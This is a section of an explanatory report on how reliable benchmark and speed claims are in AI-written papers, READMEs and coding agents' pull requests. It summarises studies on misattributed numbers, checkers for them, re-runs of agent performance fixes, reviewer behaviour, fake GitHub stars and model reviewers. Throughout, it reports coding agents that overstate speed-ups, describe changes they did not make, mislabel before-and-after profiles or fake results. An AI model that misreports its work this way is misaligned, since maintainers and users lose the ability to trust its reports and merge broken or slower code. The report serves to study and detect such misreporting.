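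The rate also ranged from 0.4% to 53.6%, depending on where the papers came from. FARS, the newest of the three research systems, had the lowest rate, and it may use better models and a more elaborate division of work among agents. The average over the 144 papers is therefore weak evidence of the rate to expect from any one current system.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues asked whether the unsupported numbers in AI-written papers were missing from the agents' files or present under another label. They used papers from Into the Unknown, a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's creators published each agent's working files along with its papers.

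A language model had judged the integrity of all 135 papers and passed only 21. In its detailed verdicts, it found evidence of typed-in results in only 1% of the relevant checks. More often, the paper's description did not match the code (52%) or the model could not trace a reported number (38%). One paper, for instance, claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs contained 320.

The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand:

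| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity in the paper | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared somewhere in the agent's files. The sample overrepresented claims that the researchers' software had already certified. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the share at 81%.

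Some of the wrong-source cases look like ordinary mix-ups. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method, but the files listed that value for the baseline. Other papers reported the result of a single run as the average of three, or a standard deviation as an error. Of the six numbers labelled "not found", some came from earlier literature and others probably came from calculations that the agent never saved, so they were not necessarily invented.

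Two members of the research team labelled the numbers without seeing the software's verdicts. After one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules, they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both had labelled. The sample is small and comes from one benchmark, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

### Why searching the logs for a number fails

An obvious way to check a number is to search for it in the project's result files. Suppose the invented CSV library's README contains a table with a row called "Sum column" and a heading "Speed-up over library X", and the value is 3.0. The result files contain these entries:

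| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum column, speed-up over library X | 2.4 |
| Sum column, speed-up over library Y | 3.0 |
| Count rows, speed-up over library X | 1.1 |
| Timeout, seconds | 3.0 |
| Loading time, seconds | 3.0 |

The claimed speed-up over library X is 3.0, but the actual speed-up was 2.4. The claim seems to have support because a search for 3.0 finds three entries, but these are a comparison with another library, a setting and a loading time.

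In the study, this kind of search accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Result files often contain thousands of values, so almost any two- or three-digit number will match one of them. To measure this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues made reported numbers wrong by changing their last digits, then searched for the altered values. About 87% still matched an entry.

This also weakens the finding that four in five unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. The annotators recorded where a value occurred, which doesn't show how it got into the paper. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, about 46 would have matched something by chance at that rate, close to the 50 that did. One of the 47 wrong-source numbers was a multiplier of 1.57 whose only match was a line reporting that a step took 1.57 seconds. An agent is very unlikely to have confused the two. The fidelity of 0.9992 is a much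 more plausible mix-up, because the metric is the same and only the method differs. Most unsupported numbers were present in the files, but the study doesn't establish how many of them the agents copied from there.

### Matching the value, the context and the decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result in the paper. It doesn't use a language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files. It works in five steps:

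1. **Collect the claims.** The checker takes each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the words around it. For a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption. It ignores whole numbers, because most are counts or years.
2. **Collect the evidence.** It reads logs, data tables and other result files that programs wrote, and stores each number with the names attached to it. Code, notes and the paper itself don't count as evidence.
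3. **Match the value.** An entry matches if it rounds to the reported number. A stored 0.87487 matches 0.8749, and a stored 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
4. **Score the context.** For each match, the checker counts the words that the claim and the entry share. It then computes

   score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both together × words in the claim)

   and keeps the best score, which has to be at least 0.12.
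5. **Compare with decoys.** It repeats steps 3 and 4 with up to ten false values close to the real one. It certifies the claim only if the reported number scores higher than every decoy.

In the CSV example, the claim has five words that matter: sum, column, speed-up, library and X. The entry for library Y shares four of them, and together the claim and entry have six distinct words. The score is 4 ÷ √(6 × 5) = 0.73, well above the minimum. The timeout and the loading time share no words with the claim and score 0.

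The decoys for 3.0 are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0. The decoy 2.4 matches the entry for library X, which shares all five words and scores 5 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 1. This is higher than the reported number's score, so the checker doesn't certify that number. The outcome depended partly on luck, because if the correct speed-up had been 2.5, no decoy would have matched it, and the entry for library Y would have led the checker to certify a false claim.

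Such errors were uncommon in the study. Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, the annotators judged 78 to be traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). But the checker certified only about 23% of the numbers that were real claims, an estimate corrected for the sampling.

The context score provides most of the checker's protection against misattribution. Without the decoys, the checker was just as precise and certified more of the traceable numbers, but it also certified 18.9% of deliberately altered values. With the decoys, it certified only 1.3% of those values. The decoys are therefore mainly useful against invented numbers.

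The researchers also gave the same evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven of those. Both methods accepted 52 of the numbers that the researchers had not used to adjust either one, and 51 of those 52 were traceable. A sensible arrangement is to use the checker to certify the numbers it can, and a language model to choose which of the rest a person should look at first.

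### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker did not certify 126 of the labelled numbers, but the annotators found a proper source for 80 of them. Treating every uncertified number as false would have been wrong in most cases.

The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, it found the right entry but the context score was slightly too low, often because the sentence contained several results and many of its words referred to the others. In six, neighbouring results had such similar names that a decoy scored as well as the real number. In the other 18, the wrong entry scored best, usually a log line or an entry with a vague name like "result".

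A developer may have run a fair benchmark on a laptop and closed the window without saving the output. The number in the README is then correct, but nobody can trace it. FabScore's rules therefore don't allow a verdict of fabrication just because code is missing. The agent has to find code or output that contradicts the result.

The opposite mistake is to treat a certified number as true, when certification means only that the number matches a recorded result with a similar description. MemPalace's 100% recall on LongMemEval was in the project's result files, so such a check could have certified it, even though the team had written fixes for the last three questions.

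### What carries over to READMEs

These studies cover research papers, scientific calculations and file reviews. None of them measured how often numbers in READMEs are invented or come from the wrong run, so their percentages don't apply to READMEs. An experiment that trains a model can take hours and fail in many ways, but a small library's benchmark may finish in a minute, so an agent has less reason to use a placeholder instead of running it. An agent can also confuse the dozens of results in a paper more easily than the one or two in many READMEs.

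The causes do carry over, because they don't depend on the subject. A rival library may not install, a test may outlast the agent's session, or the output may drop out of the context before the agent writes the summary. A number can also stay in a README for years while the code changes. "3x faster" may have been correct for version 1.0 and become a misattribution when the project released version 2.0. Pull request descriptions can similarly fail to match the code.

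MemPalace's team reported a held-out score of 98.4%, which doesn't match its own count of correct results but does match an earlier version's score on all 500 questions. Someone may have copied the number from that earlier run, although an arithmetic error is also possible. A search for "98.4" in the team's notes would have found the earlier score and seemed to confirm the claim.

The checker would not help with many headline numbers. It ignores whole numbers, so it would skip both "3x faster" and the "85x faster" in the Cal.com pull request. It also needs result files, which many projects don't publish.

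A person can apply the same idea by starting from the description of the result instead of its value. For the CSV library, that means finding the entry for summing a column, then the one for library X, and only then comparing the numbers. This leads to 2.4. The next step is to open the script that wrote the entry and check that it really timed library X, because a stand-in that waits 4.5 seconds would have left an equally tidy entry.

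## How agents' speed claims fare in code review and when re-run

A speed claim in a pull request is easier to test than one in a README because GitHub keeps both the old and the changed code. Anyone who can build the project can run the same workload on each. Qi and colleagues did this for 53 performance fixes by coding agents. Maintainers had merged 30 of them and rejected 23. Qi and colleagues also recorded how more than a thousand such fixes fared in review.

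### From 71,677 pull requests to 1,262 fixes

The fixes come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. The researchers started with the 71,677 in repositories with more than 100 stars, which run up to 24 October 2025. Six agents wrote them: GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor. The researchers picked out the performance fixes in three steps:

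1. A text filter scored each title and description for phrases typical of performance work, such as "takes too long". It kept 7,660 pull requests.
2. Two language models read each of these separately, and a third settled their disagreements. They kept 1,613 whose main purpose was to remove an inefficiency from the product itself.
3. Two researchers read each of the 1,613, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 1,262 fixes in 582 repositories.

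Most of the 351 changes that the researchers threw out in the last step were new features or clean-ups whose descriptions merely mentioned performance. A study that relied on the models alone would have counted them. The researchers also estimate that the text filter missed about a tenth of all performance fixes.

Of the 1,262 fixes, 625 were merged, 480 were closed unmerged, and 157 were still open. The study counts the 480 as rejections, although Devin closed 37 of them itself after a week without activity.

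### The half-of-claim rule

For the first re-run, the researchers drew 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Seven would not run because they needed a live database or a very large build. For each of the other 23, an agent based on Claude Opus received the old and new code, the description and the claimed numbers, but not the maintainers' decision. It ran one workload three times on each version and calculated the speed-up. If the claim concerned something other than time, such as memory, the agent compared that instead.

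A claim held if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed one:

measured speed-up − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed speed-up − 1)

The rule subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means nothing changed. Suppose a pull request claims that it makes the invented CSV library 3x faster by cutting a task from 4.5 seconds to 1.5. The claimed improvement is 3 − 1 = 2, and half of that is 1, so the measured speed-up has to be at least 1 + 1 = 2.

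| Old version | New version | Speed-up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 s | 1.5 s | 3.0 | Held |
| 4.5 s | 2.25 s | 2.0 | Held |
| 4.5 s | 3.0 s | 1.5 | Held partly |
| 4.5 s | 4.5 s | 1.0 | Failed |
| 4.5 s | 5.0 s | 0.9 | Failed |

If the description gave no figure for the improvement, the claim held at a speed-up of 1.2 or more.

The researchers chose both thresholds themselves, and the rule is lenient towards small claims. A claim of 1.1x needs a measured speed-up of only 1.05x, which three runs on a noisy machine could produce by chance.

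Even so, only six of the 23 claims held. Four held partly and 13 failed. The median speed-up was 1.02, which is practically no change. Sixteen of the claims gave a number, and the measured result reached it in only two.

Most of the successes the researchers describe reduced a count or a size. One fix made a chart redraw 37 times less often, another cut memory allocations from 218 to 27 per operation, and a third made saved data 2.8 times smaller. An agent that measures such quantities once is likely to get them right because they barely change from run to run, but running time is much easier to get wrong.

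### How the 13 claims failed

Six of the 13 fixes made the software slower. Five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change stated in its description.

The worst slowdown was in Opteryx, a database query engine. Some queries return only the first few rows of a result, and an engine can save work by applying that limit early. The agent's change was supposed to do this, but it moved the limit to after the step that selects the columns. On a query of 1,000 rows, the new version was 80 times slower than the old one.

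A fix for a Blender add-on stored the links between parent and child objects for reuse, but it made a benchmark with many simulated springs 57 times slower. The pull request included two profiles (records of where a program spends its time), labeled as before and after the change. Both came from the same branch, so they were in effect an A/A control, a comparison of one version with itself. The numbers may have been real, but at least one profile was labeled with the wrong version, which makes this a case of misattribution. A reader could not have noticed the error from the two profiles alone.

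Other claims were wrong because the changes made performance worse. A pull request for rsbuild, a build tool for websites, claimed to make a function that removes duplicate file paths 2 to 7 times faster. The new function was slower at every input size and took 2.5 times as long on 1,000 paths. Another pull request claimed to cut processor use by 98%, but it raised processor use per cached query by about 80%. Cal.com's new time-zone code ran 25% slower than the old code and returned only half of the available time slots for one zone.

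In two cases, the code lacked the change described. A fix for the softmaple project was described as splitting the website's code into smaller pieces, but nothing in the code did so, and the built site was byte-for-byte identical to the old one. A fix for the cosh project ran nearly twice as fast as the old version, but the reordering that was supposed to explain the gain was missing. The researchers counted this claim as a failure, although a timing test alone would have shown a clear speed-up.

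Such mismatches also occur outside performance work. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) automatically scored 23,247 agent pull requests and found that 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The true share may be higher, because the scoring missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. The researchers also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type and found that the most common, at 45%, was a description of changes the agent had not made.

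Two of the ten fixes whose speed claims held up at least partly also broke something. One, for a tool that shows a terminal in a web browser, cut the number of updates by 75% by waiting for a pause in the output before sending anything. When the output was steady there was no pause, so the display froze for four seconds. The other made a browser-automation tool 1.19 times as fast, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 clickable elements on a test page.

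### Merged fixes

For the second re-run, the researchers chose 30 merged fixes from 216 that had changed at least one test, taking only those they could run without a network, database, graphics processor or user interface. They measured each fix at three workload sizes: the size in the pull request's own test, a much larger one, and either the size in the claim or the largest practical size. At each size they ran both versions 12 times, in alternating order.

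Each fix was judged on the last of these sizes. It counted as delivering its speed-up if it was at least 5% faster than the old version and the difference was too large to be chance. If the description gave a number, the confidence interval of the measured speed-up also had to reach that number.

Eighteen fixes achieved the claimed speedup, and three were faster, but by less than claimed. Of the other nine, six failed to gain at least 5%, and three were slower than the old code.

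The 18 successes are weaker evidence of accurate speed claims than they seem, because only ten of the 30 descriptions gave a number. Four of those ten reached it, three fell short, and three showed no gain or a loss. The other 14 successes had no stated number to meet and only had to beat the old version by 5%.

The result often depended on the workload. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes. In java-util, a Java library, an agent replaced a search that checks every key in turn with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The new search was 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's test, but 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys.

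The same fix also introduced a bug. When keys were added in descending order, the new search could miss one that was there, and the project later had to repair this. The researchers looked for such problems by generating tests for every changed line and running them on both versions. They found that 14 of the 30 fixes changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result on input the function was meant to handle. One fix changed a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. Once more than 1,024 clients were active, the new version let a blocked client back in.

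The tests that came with the fixes offered little protection. In 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on the old code, they passed there too, so they could not show whether the fix was present. A test for rsbuild required a function to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds, but the old code needed only about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function would have had to become more than 2,000 times slower to fail the test.

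### Why the two samples can't be compared

The two re-runs differed at nearly every step, so comparing 18 out of 30 with six out of 23 doesn't show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected because | The description reported a measurement | The fix changed a test and was easy to run by itself |
| Runs of each version | 3 | 12 at each of three sizes |
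| Workload | Usually written by the agent that ran the test | Three planned sizes |
| To pass with a claim of 3x | Speed-up of at least 2 | Confidence interval that reaches 3 |
| To pass without a number | Speed-up of at least 1.2 | At least 5% better, beyond chance |

Suppose an agent claims a 3x speed-up for a fix, and the measured speed-up is 2x, with a confidence interval from 1.9x to 2.1x. The claim holds under the first rule but falls short under the second. A fix with no claimed number and a measured speed-up of 1.1x would hold only partly under the first rule but deliver under the second. Most of the merged fixes had no claimed number, which made the second rule easier for them to meet. Qi and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the difference.

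### Small samples and agent-built workloads

Both samples are too small for precise rates. Even if the researchers had drawn the 23 rejected fixes at random from a much larger group, a result of six would be compatible with a true share from about 13% to 46%. The 30 merged fixes are not a random sample, and most are small and self-contained. The gain from such a fix can easily go undetected when it is measured together with the rest of a program's work, so nine failures in 30 may overstate the failure rate.

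The workloads are a bigger problem. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, the pull request included no workload to run, so the Claude agent wrote one for the changed code. This can distort the result in either direction. If a fix helps only with very large inputs, as the binary search did, a small workload will make a true claim look false. A workload that runs only the changed function can show a large gain that users would never notice in the whole program. The slowdowns of 80 and 57 times are too large to be noise, but they may not occur on real users' inputs.

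The pull requests are also more than a year old, and coding agents have improved a lot since October 2025. But newer evidence is not much more favourable. *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) measured 82 agent pull requests from a later release of AIDev and found that 32 made the code faster, 22 made it slower and 28 made no clear difference.

The re-runs are good evidence that false speed claims are common in agents' pull requests and that some reach merged code, but they don't show what share of today's claims are false.

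### What maintainers did

Qi and colleagues found that maintainers merged 57% of the fixes that had closed. The rate was 73% for Codex, Claude Code and Jules, 50% for Copilot, 42% for Cursor and 30% for Devin. These differences are weak evidence of the quality of the agents' work, because they depend largely on who can merge it. Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from their own accounts, so another person has to accept the change. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open them from the account of the person using the agent, who often has permission to merge. Among merged fixes, that person did the merging for 81% of those from Codex, 84% from Claude Code and 95% from Cursor.

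Of these 306 self-merges, 209 took place within an hour of the pull request being opened, and 97% of those had no comment from a person. In one case, Codex changed wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves, so that zooming would reuse stored frequency data. The owner merged the 19-line change after four minutes. The new code checks whether the stored data belongs to the current recording, but it never records which recording the data came from, so for decoded audio the check always fails and the program recalculates everything.

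An empty thread does not prove that nobody tested the change, since the owner may have done so without mentioning it.

Missing reviews are also common beyond performance work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests, and only reviews by AI agents for another 23%. In repositories with both human and agent pull requests, 35% of the human ones had no review, compared with 29% of the agents'.

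Rejections were no more informative. Nobody gave a reason for 61% of the 480 rejections, and 37% closed within a day without a human comment. Doubt about the performance benefit was the stated reason in 6%, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 13 cases.

In one of those 13 pull requests, Copilot proposed storing frequently used data in a graphics modification for the game Skyrim. When a reviewer asked what the change would save in practice, Copilot conceded that "the performance gains are much smaller than initially described". The pull request closed four hours after it had opened.

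A reviewer can sometimes dismiss a speed claim without measuring anything. Copilot made a monitoring tool's module load in 13 milliseconds instead of 170 by postponing some slow imports until the first "INIT" command. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT". The number may well have been correct, but users would have gained nothing because every session would still have to do the postponed work.

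Maintainers describe their reviews rather differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners, who answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. 61% said they require more evidence when an AI wrote the code. If part of a change remained uncertain, 44% would block an AI-written pull request, but only 19% a human-written one.

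The survey and the records may both be accurate. The survey covers all kinds of changes and mostly different people, and a reviewer who wants more evidence can reject a fix without requesting that evidence. Over half of the respondents also said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves is what most often satisfies them about AI-written code, and that reasoning does not appear in the thread. It is a sensible way to look for bugs but much less reliable for predicting speed.

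### The agent's track record

The best predictor of a merge was how the repository had treated agents before. The share of fixes that ended in a merge rose with the number of pull requests from the same agent that the repository had already merged:

| Repository's history with the agent | Fixes merged |
|---|---|
| No earlier pull requests from it | 37% |
| Earlier pull requests, none merged | 31% |
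| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

How often a repository had merged earlier agent pull requests mattered even more. In repositories that had merged at most 40% of them, maintainers merged 33% of the performance fixes, compared with 84% in repositories that had merged over 90%.

By contrast, neither reported measurements nor tests made a detectable difference to whether a fix was merged. Reported measurements were slightly more common among rejected fixes (20%) than merged ones (15%), but this gap was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for which agent wrote the fix.

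This doesn't prove that maintainers trust an agent because of its past work. Some repositories merge nearly everything, often because one person both runs the agent and accepts its changes, and so they build up long records. Others reject agents' work on principle. In both kinds, the evidence in a particular pull request is unlikely to affect the decision.

The code itself had some influence on whether a fix was merged. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference remained when the researchers compared fixes by the same agent or in the same repository. They also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from the same agent and repository, and asked it to pick which fix to merge. It picked the one that had actually been merged in 33 pairs, often because the rejected fix added caches or settings that the problem didn't seem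 to need. Some of these public pull requests may have been in the model's training data, but its choices suggest that maintainers prefer simple changes, which is a good reason to merge a fix but doesn't show that it made the code faster.

Who submits a change can matter even when the code is the same. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, because they duplicated text in the model's prompt. The only response was an AI-written review from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

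In crewAI and four other repositories, maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests of all kinds and 80% of people's. Nearly all of the agents' pull requests there came from Devin. Among approved pull requests, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's were merged. But people could also merge their own work without approval, and 61% of their unapproved pull requests were merged, by the author or someone else, compared with 12% of the agents'.

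### The evidence that agents and people offer

Peng and colleagues compared the evidence in performance pull requests by agents and by people. They searched 2,807 repositories for requests from late December 2024 to 1 June 2026, kept all 1,130 eligible ones by agents, and sampled the same number by people, matched by week. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' requests and 73.3% of the people's. According to *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025), maintainers reject agents' performance pull requests more often than other pull requests by agents, so performance work may be particularly hard for agents to get merged.

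Three language models read the descriptions, comments, code and test records, and decided by majority vote what evidence each pull request offered. Agents and people offered some evidence equally often, but the main type differed:

| Main type of evidence | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Profile | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Informal local testing | 0.4% | 1.1% |

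Reasoning about the code means arguing, for example, that a change will make it faster because it removes a nested loop. Such arguments are often right, but several of the failed fixes also had plausible arguments behind them. Storing the links between objects should have meant less work for the Blender add-on, but it made the benchmark 57 times slower.

In the second quarter of 2025, a benchmark was the main evidence in 31.6% of the agent pull requests that offered any evidence. A year later the share was 60.1%, slightly above the 58.7% for people. An earlier pilot by the same group, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), found that agents offered evidence of any kind less often than people did, but that gap has since closed.

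It is less clear whether the benchmarks are sound. Peng and colleagues did not run any of the code, and they note that agents may have learned to imitate how people report benchmarks, including plausible results. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether an agent measures more often or has only become better at writing as if it does. Peng and colleagues would have counted the Blender profile as evidence.

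In each group, about half of the pull requests with evidence gave readers no number to check. This share is approximate because the researchers' software couldn't read numbers in screenshots or linked pages and sometimes mistook a setting for a result. Most pull requests that reported a metric reported only one, usually running time.

Reporting a single metric can leave out a change's drawbacks, such as the extra memory a cache needs. Among 96 pull requests that added a cache or buffer and reported a gain in speed or data access, only 17 also reported that memory use had gone up. Agents and people were equally likely to leave out the memory increase.

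People seemed more selective than agents about when to measure. They gave both evidence and a metric for 45.8% of changes aimed directly at speed or another resource, but for only 25.2% of clean-ups such as removing dead code, whose effect is easier to predict. Agents gave both for 42.3% and 37.8%, which is not a clear difference. Perhaps agents add measurements by default, while people first judge whether a change needs one.

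The human group may include some AI work, because the researchers could exclude only pull requests with visible signs of it. More importantly, neither study re-ran people's claims, so the failures that Qi and colleagues found are not evidence that agents' claims are less reliable than people's. Human optimisations can fail too. A 2016 study by Selakovic and Pradel, which Qi and colleagues cite, found that 16% of 98 JavaScript optimisations made the code slower on at least one JavaScript engine.

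## Why readers believe the numbers

A maintainer who doubts a speed claim can build both versions and time them, but most people read the claim in a README, launch post or forum thread and quickly decide whether to believe it. None of the closest experiments on that decision used benchmark claims, so the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as rating a chatbot's answers or judging short pieces of generated code.

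### Signs that a run took place

"2.97x faster" sounds more like a measurement than "about 3x faster", and a folder called "benchmarks" suggests that anyone could repeat the measurement. But a coding agent can write the number, the folder and the script without ever running the script, so none of them proves that the benchmark was run.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested a similar effect with web links in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate how far they trusted the answers. Some participants saw answers with one or five links, and others saw none. For some, the links came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer. Links raised trust, and one link raised it as much as five. Irrelevant links raised trust less than relevant ones did, but the researchers report that people still trusted those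 answers more than answers without links.

Participants could see a link's address by pointing the mouse at it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links. They tended to trust those 193 answers less, perhaps because doubt had made them look. A benchmark folder may likewise reassure many people who never open it. However, a developer choosing a library has more reason to look than these participants, who earned two dollars and had little at stake.

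Opening the folder helps only if the reader can judge the code inside. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. Its wrong assertion looked reasonable but kept repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it expected [1, 1] instead of [1].

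The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. Explanatory comments did not improve their accuracy overall. Poor comments made them more confident than no comments did (4.25 against 3.99) and less accurate than good comments did. Like an assertion, a benchmark script is a short piece of code with an obvious purpose, so a wrong one may be just as hard to spot. But the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make different mistakes.

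Trust also doesn't always determine what people do. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an experiment with 34 participants, fuller explanations raised trust in an AI reviewer, but people who trusted it more were no more likely to follow its advice. The fullest explanations led participants to reject the advice more often, possibly by giving them something to disagree with.

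Whether developers accept incorrect code may depend more on its complexity than on who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

### Popularity and fake stars

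A reader may assume that if thousands of people have seen a project, somebody must have run its benchmarks, and GitHub stars encourage this assumption. In a survey of Stack Overflow users for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 83% gave stars one of the top two scores as a measure of a project's popularity. JavaScript developers surveyed for *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) considered stars and downloads important in choosing a package, but testing only somewhat important.

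Anyone can buy stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. To find out how common this is, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, built a detector called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

- An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and then goes quiet.
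- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same group of at least 10 repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within 30 days.

StarScout found six million suspicious stars, some of them on projects that had not asked for them, because fake accounts also star well-known repositories to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories with a sudden burst of suspicious stars, which left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars. At the peak, in July 2024, 16.66% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had suspected fake-star campaigns.

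The detector found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign, but the researchers could not directly measure how many of its flags were wrong. 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, which indirectly supports the detector's accuracy.

Most of these repositories were not ordinary software projects with exaggerated benchmarks. Judging by their names, many of the deleted ones offered pirated programs, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and probably spread malware. AI projects made up 16.6% of a hand-sorted sample of those still online. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in the available records of GitHub's Trending page, although those records cover just five programming languages.

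Fake stars also attracted few real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. These are correlations, so the fake stars may not be the cause. A badly run project might buy stars and also lose users for other reasons.

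Genuine stars mislead readers of benchmark claims more often than fake ones do. A star takes one click and may only be a bookmark. The napkin-math repository had thousands of stars despite its faulty latency figure, and a reader without Jamie Brandon's experience would have had no reason to look at the code.

### Caveats get lost

Claims usually get shorter as people repeat them, and the qualifications are the easiest part to cut. MemPalace's launch post, for example, left out the warnings in the team's own notes. The regex test suite that Dan Luu used doesn't offer a single overall score, and its documentation warns that it is "a biased barometer" of some engines' speed on a selected set of tasks. Luu could still have advertised the FRE engine as the fastest in the world by averaging the results.

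Careful researchers shorten claims too. He et al. explain in a footnote that the stars they identified are only suspected fakes, then drop the word "suspected" to make the paper easier to read. Their summary also puts the six million stars counted before filtering next to the 18,617 repositories left after it, so anyone quoting that sentence could easily imply that those repositories received all six million.

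These examples show how caveats get lost, but not how often it happens.

### Seconds to make, hours to check

Luu points out in *The benchmarkpocalypse* that a person can spend seconds generating something that takes others "minutes to hours to understand". With the right tools, generating it may take none of the person's time. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. Participants took 45 to 60 minutes to judge ten assertions, about five minutes each, and still missed half of the errors.

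If a reader meets ten benchmark claims a week and each takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes five hours, mostly spent on software the reader will never use. Ignoring most of the claims is sensible, but other readers have the same reason to ignore them, so a popular claim may go unchecked.

A claim is often quicker to refute than to confirm, because a reader can reject a result after finding one serious fault but has to rule out all the likely faults before accepting it. Luu, for example, needed about a minute to find the altered test interface in FRE.

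Luu used to examine most benchmark claims in some detail but no longer has time. Luu reports seeing a fake performance gain "at least once a week". That frequency is an impression, and Luu kept no tally of sound claims, so readers cannot infer from it what share of claims are false.

### Trusting the author

Luu's rule is to presume claims false unless they come from a trusted author. For example, the pgrust project attracts many sceptical comments. Luu has not looked into its optimisations but trusts its benchmarks because Michael Malis started it. Without knowing Malis, Luu would have assumed pgrust was another low-quality rewrite by a language model. Luu admits that the rule will sometimes be wrong.

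Those errors hurt unknown authors whose results are sound. Suppose a reader sees 100 claims. Ten come from authors the reader trusts, and nine of these are sound. The other 90 come from strangers, and 30 of these are sound. A reader who accepts claims only from trusted authors avoids 60 unsound claims but also rejects 30 of the 39 sound ones. Newcomers can't easily earn trust, because readers who follow this rule don't look at their evidence.

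Reputation is useful because a known author has something to lose by publishing a false number, but it protects readers much less against honest mistakes. An O'Reilly book reused the napkin-math figures, and Sakana AI was well known when it announced speed-ups that its own system had faked.

An author's record is also weaker evidence when an agent did the work, because it may show how carefully that person used to measure by hand. The practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed seem to recognise this. They gave less weight to the author's track record for AI-written pull requests than for human ones, and more to the expertise of the person who prompted the AI. In practice, though, an agent's own history in a repository predicted whether maintainers merged its performance fixes.

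### Language models as reviewers

People who lack the time to read could have a language model do it for them, but when Luu tried this with performance claims, the models' verdicts had some relation to Luu's own but were "often quite wrong".

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested model reviewers on papers with invented results. GPT-5 wrote about 100 machine-learning papers for each of six approaches without running any experiments. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored each paper from 1 to 10. The same models also scored 200 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, so that the researchers could decide which average score should count as acceptance. A threshold of 7 best matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Real papers that scored 6.67 or more had at least an even chance of acceptance.

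| Approach | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
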